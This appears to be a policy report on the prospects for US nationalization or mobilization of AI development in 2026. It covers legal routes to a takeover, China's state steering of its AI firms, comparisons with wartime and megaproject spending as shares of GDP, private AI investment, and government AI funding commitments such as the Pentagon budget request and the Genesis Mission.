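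A president who seized an AI company might still achieve something before he had to give it back. The government held the steel mills for most of eight weeks in 1952 before returning them. In that time, officials could copy an AI company's model weights, and returning the buildings would not undo that.

If Congress authorized a takeover, the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment would require "just compensation", normally the market price. The government might have to pay for more than equipment. The Army took over a laundry in Omaha during the Second World War, and in 1949 the Supreme Court ruled that the owner could also claim compensation for customers it lost during the takeover. A leading AI developer could make a similar claim for a much larger business.

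The clause does not forbid a takeover, but it makes one expensive. In AI 2027, the President uses the Defense Production Act to force a merger on the trailing companies. The clause could make that merger more expensive too, because the owners could sue for the market value of the compute they lost.

Contracts and share purchases avoid most of these difficulties because the company agrees to them. In August 2025 the government took about 10 percent of the chip maker Intel. Two months earlier it had obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, a single share that carries a veto over decisions such as moving the headquarters. A golden share in an AI company might carry a veto over releasing a model. Neither kind of stake by itself speeds up research unless the government pays for new shares and the company spends the money on compute.

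### How China directs its companies

China's government has less need to take over AI companies, because it can steer them while they remain private. Large private companies commonly have Communist Party committees, state funds invest heavily in chip makers, and regulators require public generative AI services to register. State-backed investors hold 1 percent stakes in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba, and the investor in the ByteDance subsidiary can appoint a director.

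In 2017 China's science ministry named a "national team" for AI and gave each member a field: self-driving cars for Baidu, city management for Alibaba, medical imaging for Tencent and speech for iFlytek. In emergencies, the National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian property, and Chinese courts are very unlikely to stop the government the way the US Supreme Court stopped Truman. Despite these powers, China has still not set up one unified national project. This suggests that a government with ample legal power may see no reason to merge its companies.

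### What Washington did in 2026

The US government came closest to compelling a frontier developer in its February dispute with Anthropic, but the outcome worked against mobilization. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, which pushed a leading developer out of defence work instead of drawing it further in. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures against it. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation.

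By June, public discussion had turned to ownership. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposed state management and ownership of AI. A month later, Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) accused Trump's supporters of hypocrisy for "cheerfully handing the federal government ownership stakes in private companies" after years of calling Democrats socialists.

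The agreement that followed covered safety but not ownership. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

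On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on deadlines. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. A committee of its board should also meet by then to review compliance, CNA reports. Because the companies hire the auditors themselves, the government gets less insight than it would from its own inspectors.

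On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, which is a coordinating group rather than a research laboratory. Its other leading members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, according to Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton*. It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's role. It will also examine how companies report hacks and other incidents, and how the government could respond better with the powers it already has, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026).

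The Justice Department announced a separate task force on 5 November. It will coordinate prosecutions, including those of foreign agents and criminals who misuse AI, and advise on legislation that avoids "burdensome regulation", according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

Two days before the announcement, Democrats had won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, by Wiblin's count. If they hold exactly those numbers and all vote together, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes most bills require there. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so they would need 11 Republican senators and 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks 60 votes for an AI safety bill are probably within reach, but expects Trump to veto it and doubts that Congress could override the veto without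 weakening the bill.

### The debate over nationalization

The most direct recent call for nationalization comes from the left. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that "oligarchs" should not control it when people's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives are at stake. Some readers thought he was calling for a bailout. He replied in a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), that he had never wanted to bail out the owners and hoped to make the left more ambitious about expropriating them. Confiscation without payment would face a challenge under the Takings Clause.

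Ackerman also warns that AI is becoming embedded in the "Security State". Yet his remedy, nationalization, would probably make AI companies work even more closely with the military and intelligence services. Aschenbrenner wants the government involved partly because it can protect models from spies and use them in defence. Both think private companies should not control the technology, but they would want very different things from a state project.

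Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, looks for a middle way in the history of the Tennessee Valley Authority. During the First World War, the US government began building a dam and factories on the Tennessee River to make ingredients for explosives. Henry Ford tried to acquire the site in 1921, but Congress turned him down and later made the site part of a public power company. Kim uses this precedent to argue for a larger government role in managing computing capacity, electricity and data. He also describes proposals for golden shares with a veto on public safety and for publicly held non-voting shares that would give citizens part of the profits.

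Opponents distrust the state more than they distrust the companies. Adam Thierer argues in the R Street Institute article that every major technological revolution brings calls for central control, always in the name of safety, security, jobs or sharing wealth. That pattern does not show that the calls are always wrong, and governments have sometimes acted on them. In 1946 Congress gave the federal government ownership of nearly all nuclear material and the plants that made it, and private companies could not own reactors until 1954. Some opponents also argue that state control would slow AI development.

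In *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) makes the narrower complaint that presidents of both parties have used a wartime law to subsidize favoured industries by defining national defence ever more broadly. This history gives opponents less reason to rely on legal limits, because a president who can use the Act for oil refineries would have little trouble connecting AI to defence. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also concludes that the Act's application to AI "can be substantial".

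AI companies have asked for binding rules, but nothing close to state ownership. On 30 November Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps develop the next one. He also suggested letting the government block training runs and releases. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence.

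Ya Libnan reports that Sacks dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones cannot. His concern about fixed costs is fair, but it is a less persuasive argument against a power to stop the largest training runs, since few small companies could afford one anyway.

None of these arguments depends on how likely nationalization is. Aschenbrenner predicts a government project but gives no probability, so neither side has published odds to compare with the historical record.

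### Supervision or mobilization

US policy up to December 2026 points towards supervision, most of it voluntary. Officials were setting dates for audits, coordinating prosecutions and studying which powers they already had. They were not placing priority orders for chips, negotiating over companies' compute or asking Congress for construction money on a wartime scale, as a government preparing to mobilize would. The government was using the Defense Production Act, but for munitions and energy.

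Public opinion also favours restraint. Wiblin cites polls in which four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, and 67 percent think AI is advancing too quickly, compared with 2 percent who think it is advancing too slowly. A president who wanted to spend heavily on speeding up AI development would have to persuade the public, or act during a crisis that changed its mind.

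The current direction could still change quickly. As long as the Act remains in force, the president can issue priority orders for chips or cloud services without a new law, possibly within days of a war or a serious attack. To take over a company, the government would need action by Congress, money for compensation or the owners' consent. The powers that Amodei wants could also make a later takeover easier, because officials need to know where the compute is and who is using it to block a training run, and they would need the same information to pool compute.

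## War and megaproject spending as shares of GDP

The usual comparisons for a national AI project imply very different budgets. US spending on the Second World War peaked at nearly 38 percent of GDP, more than ninety times the Manhattan Project's 0.4 percent.

Spending as a share of the same year's GDP is more useful for comparing programmes from different eras than inflation-adjusted cost, which ignores economic growth. The War of 1812 cost about $1.6 billion in 2011 prices, but Daggett (2010) calculates in *Costs of Major U.S. Wars* that it consumed more than 2 percent of GDP at its height. The same share of GDP in 2010 was more than $300 billion.

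Most of the American figures below come from Daggett and from Stine's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009), both written for the Congressional Research Service, and from the federal budget series in the U.S. Government Printing Office's *Historical Tables*. The American railway figure comes from the White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the 2026 Economic Report of the President. The economic historian Mark Harrison estimated the British and Soviet war shares, and B. R. Mitchell estimated railway investment in Victorian Britain. The highway and telecom shares are rougher because they rest on approximate yearly spending.

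| Programme or boom | Peak year | Share of GDP | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1944 or 1945 | 0.4% | Stine |
| Apollo programme | 1966 | 0.4% | Stine |
| NASA as a whole | 1966 | 0.8% | Berg and Ho |
| US interstate highways | Mid-1960s | About 0.4% | Federal highway funding and GDP |
| US telecom boom | 2000 | About 1.2% | Industry capital spending and GDP |
| US railways before the Civil War | 1854 | 2.6% | White House |
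| British railways | 1847 | Nearly 7% | Mitchell |
| US defence, late Cold War | 1986 | 6.2% | Federal budget series |
| US defence, Vietnam War | 1968 | 9.5% | Daggett |
| US defence, Korean War | 1953 | 14.2% | Federal budget series |
| US defence, Second World War | 1944 | 37.8% | Federal budget series |
| British war spending | 1943 | 55% of national income | Harrison |
| Soviet war spending | 1942–43 | About 61% | Harrison |

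Private investment booms took larger shares of GDP than the best-known state megaprojects. Aschenbrenner points out in *Situational Awareness* that British railway companies invested a total of about 40 percent of GDP between 1841 and 1850, or roughly 4 percent a year on average. Among the state programmes in the table, only the military ones exceeded 1 percent.

Military spending can also rise quickly. US defence outlays went from $1.7 billion in 1940 to $66.7 billion in 1943, or from under 2 percent of GDP to 37 percent. They fell just as fast after the war, to $9.1 billion in 1948. The Cold War is a closer precedent for a long programme, because the United States spent more than 7 percent of GDP on defence every year from 1951 to 1971.

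### Why published figures differ

Popular rankings often put the Manhattan Project at 0.9 percent of GDP, more than twice Stine's figure. They divide several years of spending by a single year of GDP. They start from a cost of about $36 billion in today's prices, which TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo, the ISS* (2026) gives for the whole project. That is about $2 billion in 1945 money, or 0.9 percent of that year's US GDP of about $228 billion.

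Other estimates of the total give almost the same result. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, puts spending through the end of 1945 at $1.89 billion, and Stine gives $2.2 billion through 1946. These are 0.8 and 1.0 percent of 1945 GDP.

Stine's 0.4 percent is a true peak-year share, but she probably assigns it to the wrong year, 1946. In a chart by Wellerstein that the Veterans Breakfast Club reproduces, the project's monthly expenses peak around 1944 and drop sharply after the autumn of 1945. Stine's own percentages also suggest an earlier year. She reports peak spending as 0.4 percent of GDP and 1 percent of federal outlays, which is possible only if federal outlays were around 40 percent of GDP. They were in 1944 and 1945, but by 1946 they had fallen to about 25 percent. At its peak, the project therefore spent roughly $0.9 billion in a year, or two-fifths of its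 total cost.

The two figures for Apollo differ because one covers only the Moon programme and the other covers all of NASA. In fiscal 1966 the Moon programme received $3.0 billion, or 0.4 percent of a GDP of about $770 billion. NASA as a whole, which also ran other space flights, satellites and research centres, paid out about $5.9 billion, or 0.8 percent. Stine gives only $4.5 billion for the whole agency, which would be 0.6 percent. Her number matches NASA's appropriation for research and development and seems to leave out its buildings and much of its staff.

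The choice of definition matters even more for the Korean War. Daggett puts the war itself at 4.2 percent of GDP in 1952 and all defence spending at 13.2 percent. The United States was also rearming in Europe, so most of the money did not go to the war in Korea. Total defence spending peaked as a share of GDP in 1953. The two definitions give similar figures for the Second World War, with the war itself at 35.8 percent of GDP in 1945 and all defence spending at 37.5 percent, because the United States had spent so little on its army and navy beforehand.

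Harrison's shares are not strictly comparable with the American budget figures because he divides British war spending by national income, which excludes depreciation of machines and buildings and is therefore smaller than GDP. His figure for the United States is about 42 percent, compared with 37.8 percent in the budget series. If the same difference applied to Britain, its 55 percent would be about 50 percent of GDP.

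Funding for the interstate highways came to about 0.4 percent of GDP in fiscal 1965. The federal government set aside about $2.7 billion, and the states added roughly a tenth of the cost. The 2 percent figure sometimes given for the interstates is close to what all levels of American government spent on every kind of road in the mid-1960s, including repairs.

Estimates of American railway spending range from the White House's 2.6 percent of GDP to about 6 percent for the boom after the Civil War. Historians reconstructed both railway spending and GDP for those years, because official GDP figures begin in 1929.

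Claims that AI has already outspent every megaproject usually compare cumulative totals. TechRadar compares $1.6 trillion of AI investment since 2013 with $36 billion for the Manhattan Project and $250–300 billion for Apollo. The AI total covers the whole world and more than a decade, and the historical costs are adjusted for inflation but not for economic growth. A programme with the same total cost relative to GDP as the Manhattan Project would cost about $280 billion today, nearly eight times the inflation-adjusted figure.

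### Private AI investment in 2026

AI investment is hard to measure for similar reasons. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, estimates that AI investment was about 0.8 percent of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026. With GDP at about $32 trillion a year, that is an annual rate of roughly $255 billion.

Company plans give a much larger number. According to a Financial Times count after first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, which is 2.3 percent of GDP.

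About half of the gap comes from timing and accounting. The $725 billion covers the whole year, and spending was rising fast. The four companies bought about $130 billion of property and equipment in the first quarter, or 1.6 percent of that quarter's GDP, according to company filings that the Federal Reserve (2026) compiled. To reach $725 billion, they would have to average almost $200 billion a quarter for the rest of the year. Some of the plans also include equipment on long leases, which the Federal Reserve's figures leave out.

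The rest of the gap comes from what each measure includes. The companies' figures cover data centers abroad, servers not used for AI, and Amazon's warehouses. The 0.8 percent covers only investment in the United States. Epoch AI estimates spending on computers for AI, the largest item, by extending the 2015–2022 trend in computer spending to the present and attributing everything above it to AI. It then adds data-center construction and its own estimate for networking equipment. If companies are cutting other computer purchases to pay for AI, this method underestimates AI spending.

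Epoch AI assumes that about 70 percent of spending on data-center networks takes place in the United States. If that share applied to everything the four companies bought, their purchases there would have been 1.1 percent of GDP in the first quarter, not far above 0.8 percent.

Leases have the opposite effect. When Microsoft rents a data center that a developer built, the building counts towards the 0.8 percent but not towards Microsoft's capital spending. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, warn that company figures could increasingly understate AI investment as the large cloud companies lease more of their capacity.

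Both measures have risen since the spring. Amazon has raised its plan to about $220 billion and Alphabet to between $195 billion and $205 billion, bringing the four companies' total to roughly $760 billion, or 2.4 percent of GDP. If American AI investment rose in proportion to those plans, the narrower measure would average up to about 1.3 percent over the rest of 2026.

It is clearer that AI investment is rising than how large it is. Klein (2026), in *The Growth Impulse from the Data Center Boom*, finds that capital spending by the four companies and Oracle rose from 1 percent of GDP in early 2025 to about 2 percent in early 2026. A still wider measure, from the economics newsletter Apricitas, combines all American investment in data centers, computers and software and reaches about 3.5 percent of GDP, but most of that is software, much of it unrelated to AI.

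These shares don't measure how much of the American economy is working on AI, because the country imports much of the hardware. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports an estimate by Soto and colleagues that AI investment contributed 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1 percent annualized growth in the first quarter of 2026, even though net imports of computers and parts subtracted 0.45 points. The Manhattan Project, by contrast, spent most of its money on American plants and workers. A state AI programme that took the same share of GDP would put less strain on the domestic economy and more on chip factories in Taiwan and memory makers in South Korea.

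### What 1, 5 and 40 percent of GDP would add

Even by the narrow measure, private AI investment already takes twice the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP and about the same share as NASA in 1966. Measured by the companies' plans, its share is about six times the Manhattan Project's peak.

| Share of US GDP | Dollars a year | Compared with the four companies' plans for 2026 ($760 billion) | Compared with US AI investment in early 2026 ($255 billion a year) |
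|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% (Manhattan Project) | $128 billion | 0.17 times | 0.5 times |
| 0.8% (NASA in 1966) | $256 billion | 0.34 times | 1 time |
| 1% | $320 billion | 0.42 times | 1.3 times |
| 5% | $1.6 trillion | 2.1 times | 6.3 times |
| 40% | $12.8 trillion | 17 times | 50 times |

A second Manhattan Project would cost $128 billion a year, less than Amazon alone planned to invest in 2026. If the government added that amount to the four companies' spending without displacing private money or raising prices, total spending would rise by 17 percent. If a leading project's compute rose by the same proportion, and compute was already growing fourfold a year, the project would gain about six weeks.

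A programme of 5 percent of GDP would triple the total and, on the same generous assumptions, bring progress forward by about ten months. Aschenbrenner has roughly this scale in mind when he expects Congress to appropriate trillions. The programme would also exceed the country's entire military spending, which was roughly 3 percent of GDP in 2026.

Forty percent of GDP is roughly what a country can spend when it fears defeat, but it is not a realistic AI budget. For the United States it would be $12.8 trillion a year, more than chip makers could absorb. Wartime output rose very quickly, but manufacturers then could convert existing car plants and shipyards.

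The Manhattan Project was also mostly a construction project, which makes it a better comparison for data centers than its reputation as a research programme suggests. Wellerstein calculates that 73 percent of the money went on plant, meaning construction and other one-off costs. The Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists designed the bombs, received 4 percent of the total, and most of the rest went to the factories that produced enriched uranium and plutonium. An AI project would probably spend a similarly large share of its budget on chips, buildings and power.

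Officials first estimated that the project would cost $148 million, but it ended up costing about fifteen times as much. Few members of Congress knew what the money was for, so they were in a weak position to object. In February 1944, congressional leaders gave the War Department what Stine calls essentially a "blank check".

The Manhattan Project was easy to hide because it was a small part of war spending. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* estimates that the bomb cost $20 billion in 1996 prices, or 0.6 percent of the war's total cost of about $3.3 trillion. A secret AI programme costing 0.4 percent of GDP could still fit inside the defence budget, but one costing 5 percent would be too large, so Congress would have to approve it openly and decide how to pay for it.

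### How governments paid for wars

Taxes covered about 43 percent of federal spending in the four fiscal years from mid-1941 to mid-1945. Before the war the income tax fell mainly on the rich. The number of people who owed it rose from about 4 million in 1939 to more than 42 million in 1945, and from 1943 employers deducted the tax from wages. Companies paid a steep tax on excess profits.

The government borrowed most of the rest. Federal debt held by the public rose from a little over 40 percent of GDP in 1940 to more than 105 percent in 1946. Borrowing stayed cheap because the Federal Reserve agreed in 1942 to hold interest rates down to three-eighths of a percent on short-term Treasury bills and 2.5 percent on long-term bonds. To do this, it had to buy bonds with newly created money whenever private buyers wanted a higher return.

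New money on that scale would normally push up prices, so the government controlled prices and rationed goods such as sugar, meat, petrol and tyres. It stopped civilian car production in February 1942. With fewer things to buy, households saved about a quarter of their after-tax income in 1943 and 1944 and put much of those savings into war bonds, so rationing also helped to finance the war.

The United States also had idle workers and factories. Almost 15 percent of the labour force was unemployed in 1940, and real output grew by about three-quarters over the next four years. The country could therefore spend nearly two-fifths of GDP on the war without a collapse in civilian consumption.

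Britain was much closer to full employment and needed help from abroad. It raised the standard rate of income tax to 50 percent, took American supplies under Lend-Lease and borrowed from countries in its empire. By the end of the war its public debt was about two and a half times GDP. The Soviet state diverted goods and labour to the war, and many civilians went hungry.

Smaller programmes needed none of this. Congress paid for most of the Korean War by raising taxes in 1950 and 1951, and federal debt kept falling relative to GDP. Apollo fitted into the ordinary budget. An AI programme of a few percent of GDP would therefore be closer to the Korean War than to the Second World War. Rationing advanced chips and electricity would be more relevant to it than rationing consumer goods such as sugar and petrol, which do not limit the supply of AI chips.

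### How much room the US budget has

The United States began the Second World War with federal debt below half of GDP. In 2026 the debt held by the public was already about equal to GDP, and net interest cost more than $1 trillion a year, or over 3 percent of GDP, compared with about 1.4 percent in 1945, at the height of war borrowing.

Even before any mobilization, the administration's budget for fiscal 2027 projects a deficit of $2.2 trillion, with outlays of $8.1 trillion and receipts of $5.9 trillion. Borrowing another $1.6 trillion for an AI programme would raise the deficit to $3.8 trillion, between 11 and 12 percent of GDP. The government ran deficits of about 15 percent of GDP in 2020 and 12 percent in 2021, during the pandemic, and about 30 percent in 1943.

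The extra interest would be bearable at first. At a rate of 4.5 percent, each year of the programme would add $72 billion to annual interest costs. Five years would add $8 trillion of debt and $360 billion of annual interest, about 1 percent of GDP.

A larger danger is that heavy borrowing would raise the interest rate on existing debt as the government refinanced it. If investors demanded one percentage point more, annual interest costs would rise by more than $300 billion once all the debt had been refinanced. The Federal Reserve could hold rates down as it did in the 1940s, but it would risk inflation unless the government also restrained private spending. Unemployment was 4.4 percent in December 2025, according to the White House, so there was far less idle labour than in 1940 to absorb the extra demand.

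Raising taxes would avoid these problems, but a programme of 5 percent of GDP would require federal receipts to rise by about 27 percent. Congress accepted larger increases after Pearl Harbor. Votes for such an increase would be much harder to win in peacetime to build data centers, especially while private investors were willing to pay for so many.

Supporters of a state programme can reply that AI would bring in money, unlike tanks and Moon rockets. Stine notes that the government was the customer for both the atomic bomb and Apollo, so neither had to earn a commercial return. A government that lent to AI companies or took shares in them might recover much of its outlay. But it would also risk the companies overbuilding, and it would have to keep spending because AI chips lose much of their value within a few years as better ones arrive. Defence budgets shrink after wars end, but an AI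 race has no obvious point at which a government could stop spending.

Proposals so far have been modest. CBO (2026), the budget office of Congress, estimated in its June 2026 analysis of the president's budget that extra defence funding, directed particularly at drones and AI infrastructure, would lead to $335 billion of spending from 2027 to 2036. That averages about $34 billion a year, or 0.1 percent of GDP. Even if all of it went to AI, that share would be about a quarter of the Manhattan Project's at its peak.

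## Government money committed to AI from 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, governments endorsed well over $1 trillion of AI investment. Most of that money belonged to private companies. Much of the rest was loans, share purchases and budget requests that no legislature had approved by December 2026.

### Four kinds of commitment

A government can spend money outright, for example on a grant or a supercomputer. Taxpayers do not get this money, called public outlay, back. A government can also lend money or guarantee a company's borrowing, in which case it loses only what the borrower fails to repay. It can buy shares, which may gain or lose value. A president can also appear with executives as they promise to invest their companies' own money, which costs the treasury nothing.

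Stargate is easily mistaken for US government spending. On 21 January 2025, the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, joined President Trump at the White House and promised to invest $500 billion in American data centers over four years. That is $125 billion a year, or about 0.4 percent of US GDP, the same share as the Manhattan Project at its peak. The federal government put in no money, so the announcement did not mean that the United States had begun a government AI project of that size. Trump did offer to use emergency powers to speed up construction. The only state money among the four founding investors came from MGX, a technology investor that Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund helped to set up.

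Three weeks later President Macron announced €109 billion for AI in France, nearly 4 percent of French GDP. The United Arab Emirates had promised €30–50 billion of it for a one-gigawatt data-center campus, and the Canadian investment firm Brookfield €20 billion. This is outside money that doesn't draw on the French budget. But the Emirati part comes largely from state-backed investors, so France counts it as a private pledge while Abu Dhabi counts it as an equity stake.

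Governments also take time to spend the money they commit. In the United States, the president requests a sum, Congress appropriates it, an agency obligates it by signing contracts, and the Treasury pays the contractors. Only the last step is an outlay. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticizes the Pentagon for having obligated only half of its one-time money from July 2025 almost a year after Congress passed it.

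| Commitment | Headline sum | Kind | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip factory grants | $39 billion | Public outlay | Appropriated in 2022 |
| Pentagon AI infrastructure | $46 billion | Public outlay | Requested |
| Genesis Mission, federal agencies | Over $5 billion | Public outlay | Announced, partly appropriated |
| Genesis Mission, companies | $2.5 billion | Private pledge | Announced |
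| Stargate | $500 billion | Private pledge | Announced |
| Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital | Up to $200 billion | Loans | Lending authority in law |
| Intel | $8.9 billion | Equity stake | Completed in 2025 |
| China's third chip fund | 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) | Equity stakes | Capital committed in 2024 |
| China's state venture fund | 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion) | Equity stakes | 100 billion yuan from the central government |
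| EU InvestAI | €200 billion | €50 billion public, €150 billion private pledges | Announced |
| France | €109 billion | Private pledges, some from foreign state investors | Announced |
| US technology companies in the UK | £31 billion | Private pledge | Announced |
| Japan's chip and AI plan | ¥10 trillion ($65 billion) | Public outlay, loans, guarantees and equity | Plan to 2030, funded year by year |
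| South Korea's growth fund | 150 trillion won ($105 billion) | Guaranteed bonds and private money | Launched in December 2025 |

### The Pentagon's AI budget

The Pentagon requested only about $1.8 billion labeled as AI spending in each of fiscal 2024 and 2025. (The US fiscal year begins the previous October.) For fiscal 2026 it requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and AI, about $9.4 billion of which would go to aerial drones. Drones use AI, but buying them doesn't help train more capable general-purpose models.

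The request for fiscal 2027 is far larger. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $102.5 billion for "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy". Of this, $53.6 billion is for drones and defences against them, $46 billion is for "sovereign" AI infrastructure (computing capacity that the government largely owns), $2.4 billion is for a classified programme called AI-Enabled Deterrence, and $500 million is for a set of showcase AI projects.

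The Pentagon justifies the $46 billion by saying that its offices have wasted money by buying separate clusters of AI chips as needs arose. It wants to replace these clusters with a central site for training models, regional computing centers near its military commands, and small containerized systems for use in the field. Contractors would own and run some of the capacity. If a gigawatt of AI data centers costs about $40 billion, which is toward the low end of industry estimates, the whole sum would pay for a little over one gigawatt. Aschenbrenner expected the largest private cluster to reach that size in 2026.

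Other published figures for the programme differ in what they cover. The law firm Greenberg Traurig gives $58.5 billion, which includes a network linking the armed services' sensors and commanders, and describes the $46 billion as a multi-year investment. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* reports a sum that probably covers part of the same plan. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* counts only the procurement account, and most of the remaining money presumably falls under research and operations. Adding these figures together would count some money more than once. According to Defence Blog, the programme had no funding in fiscal 2025 or 2026.

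All of the $46 billion depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some spending with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. The Pentagon asked for $350 billion this way, on top of $1.1 trillion through the regular yearly budget. The administration had also used reconciliation the year before, when the Department of Defense's *DoD FY2026 Mandatory Funding Overview* put one-time money at $113.3 billion and Congress approved roughly $150 billion. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon's acting finance chief at the time said that one-time money gave the department "more flexibility on when we obligate those funds".

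The House and Senate appropriations committees disliked the idea. MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill* reports that the House committee called it "risky and uncoordinated". In July the House adopted a blueprint for a reconciliation bill with $60 billion for defence, about a sixth of what Trump wanted, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*. In November the Senate committee moved nearly $69 billion of the request into its regular defence bill. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* lists missile defence, drones and munitions among the priorities, but not AI infrastructure.

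A funding request can shrink greatly in Congress, as the one for drones did. *Trump's FY27 Budget Proposal Includes $1.5T for Pentagon* (Edwards, 2026) cites a plan to spend nearly $55 billion in fiscal 2027 on a new drone organisation, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The House committee gave the group $1 billion and the Senate committee added $3 billion. Both left room for Congress to provide more through reconciliation, but the prospects were poor by late 2026. Defense Daily's *Trump Urges Senate To Move ‘Immediately’ On $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill* reports that Trump was still pressing for the full $350 billion after the midterm elections. Republicans had few working days left before Democrats took control of both chambers, and senior Senate Democrats dismissed the idea that a defence reconciliation bill would pass before then. The stopgap funding law could not supply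 the money either, because stopgaps extend only regular spending.

Some government money for AI may not be public. In May, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote to the leaders of Congress about what he called a shortage of "strategic compute", a reserve of chips, data centers and power under government control. He cited a New York Times report that the White House had approved $9 billion for the spy agencies to catch up on AI, though White House approval is not an appropriation. OpenAI has an interest in such a reserve because the government would use it to run models that OpenAI sells. Still, Lehane gave the example of Los Alamos National Laboratory, which could run OpenAI's o3 model on classified work because it already had a suitable supercomputer. He argued that few agencies did.

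### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, the administration's best-known AI programme, has a much smaller budget than the Pentagon's request. Trump launched it by executive order on 24 November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. The order told the Energy Department to link the national laboratories' supercomputers and data, train a foundation model on them, and connect the model to robotic laboratories that can test the hypotheses it generates (University of Washington, 2025). The mission is not a national project, despite official comparisons with the Manhattan Project, because the frontier companies contribute tools and computing time while continuing to run their own models and research.

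The Energy Department announced $320 million for the Genesis Mission in December 2025, to fund a science cloud, AI models and automated laboratories. In March 2026 it invited research teams to compete for another $293 million. In July the White House extended the programme to more than 15 agencies and announced more than $5 billion for it (*Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) itemizes about $2 billion of this. The Pentagon expected to commit more than $200 million in fiscal 2026 and $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027, while the National Science Foundation planned over $400 million for 20 test beds and $100 million for AI-ready datasets. The Pentagon's $1.3 billion depends on a fiscal 2027 budget that Congress had not yet passed.

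Skinner (2026) reported that the Energy Department had made 278 awards "sharing up to $5 billion", but FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* connects the same awards to the $293 million competition. FedScoop's account is far more plausible because it implies an average of about $1 million per research team, compared with $18 million under Skinner's.

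The White House asked for $1.2 billion in fiscal 2027 for the Energy Department's new AI and quantum office, mainly to set up AI supercomputers. It also proposed cutting the department's Office of Science, which pays for much of the underlying research, by 13 percent to $7.1 billion, according to FedScoop's *Energy needs ‘a lot more’ funding to reach Genesis Mission goals*. Both chambers of Congress rejected the $1.2 billion, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. A Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis Mission work across three offices. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, said in November that funding limited its scale.

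Companies have filled part of the gap, mostly in kind. In July the Department of Energy (2026) counted more than $800 million of partner support, including cloud credits, access to models and expertise, with some direct funding. In October 11 companies pledged $2.4 billion. MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* (2026) lists the amounts:

| Company | Pledge |
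|---|---|
| Nvidia | $1 billion |
| AMD | $500 million |
| OpenAI | $200 million |
| Anthropic, Google | $150 million each |
| AMP, Emerald AI | $100 million each |
| Amazon Web Services, Armada, Crusoe, Micron | $50 million each |

The $2.4 billion that 11 companies pledged to the Genesis Mission is in compute credits, not cash. The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms* points out that the White House did not say when the companies would deliver the credits or how they had valued them. A company that values credits at its normal prices can pledge much more than it costs the company to provide them. At $2.50 an hour for each H100 chip, $2.4 billion would pay for about 110,000 H100s for one year. That would be valuable for university science, but OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

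Some of the money also comes from abroad. GovCon Wire reports that the Energy Department and Japan launched a $1 billion partnership in June 2026, making Japan the mission's first international participant.

### Supercomputers, land and loans

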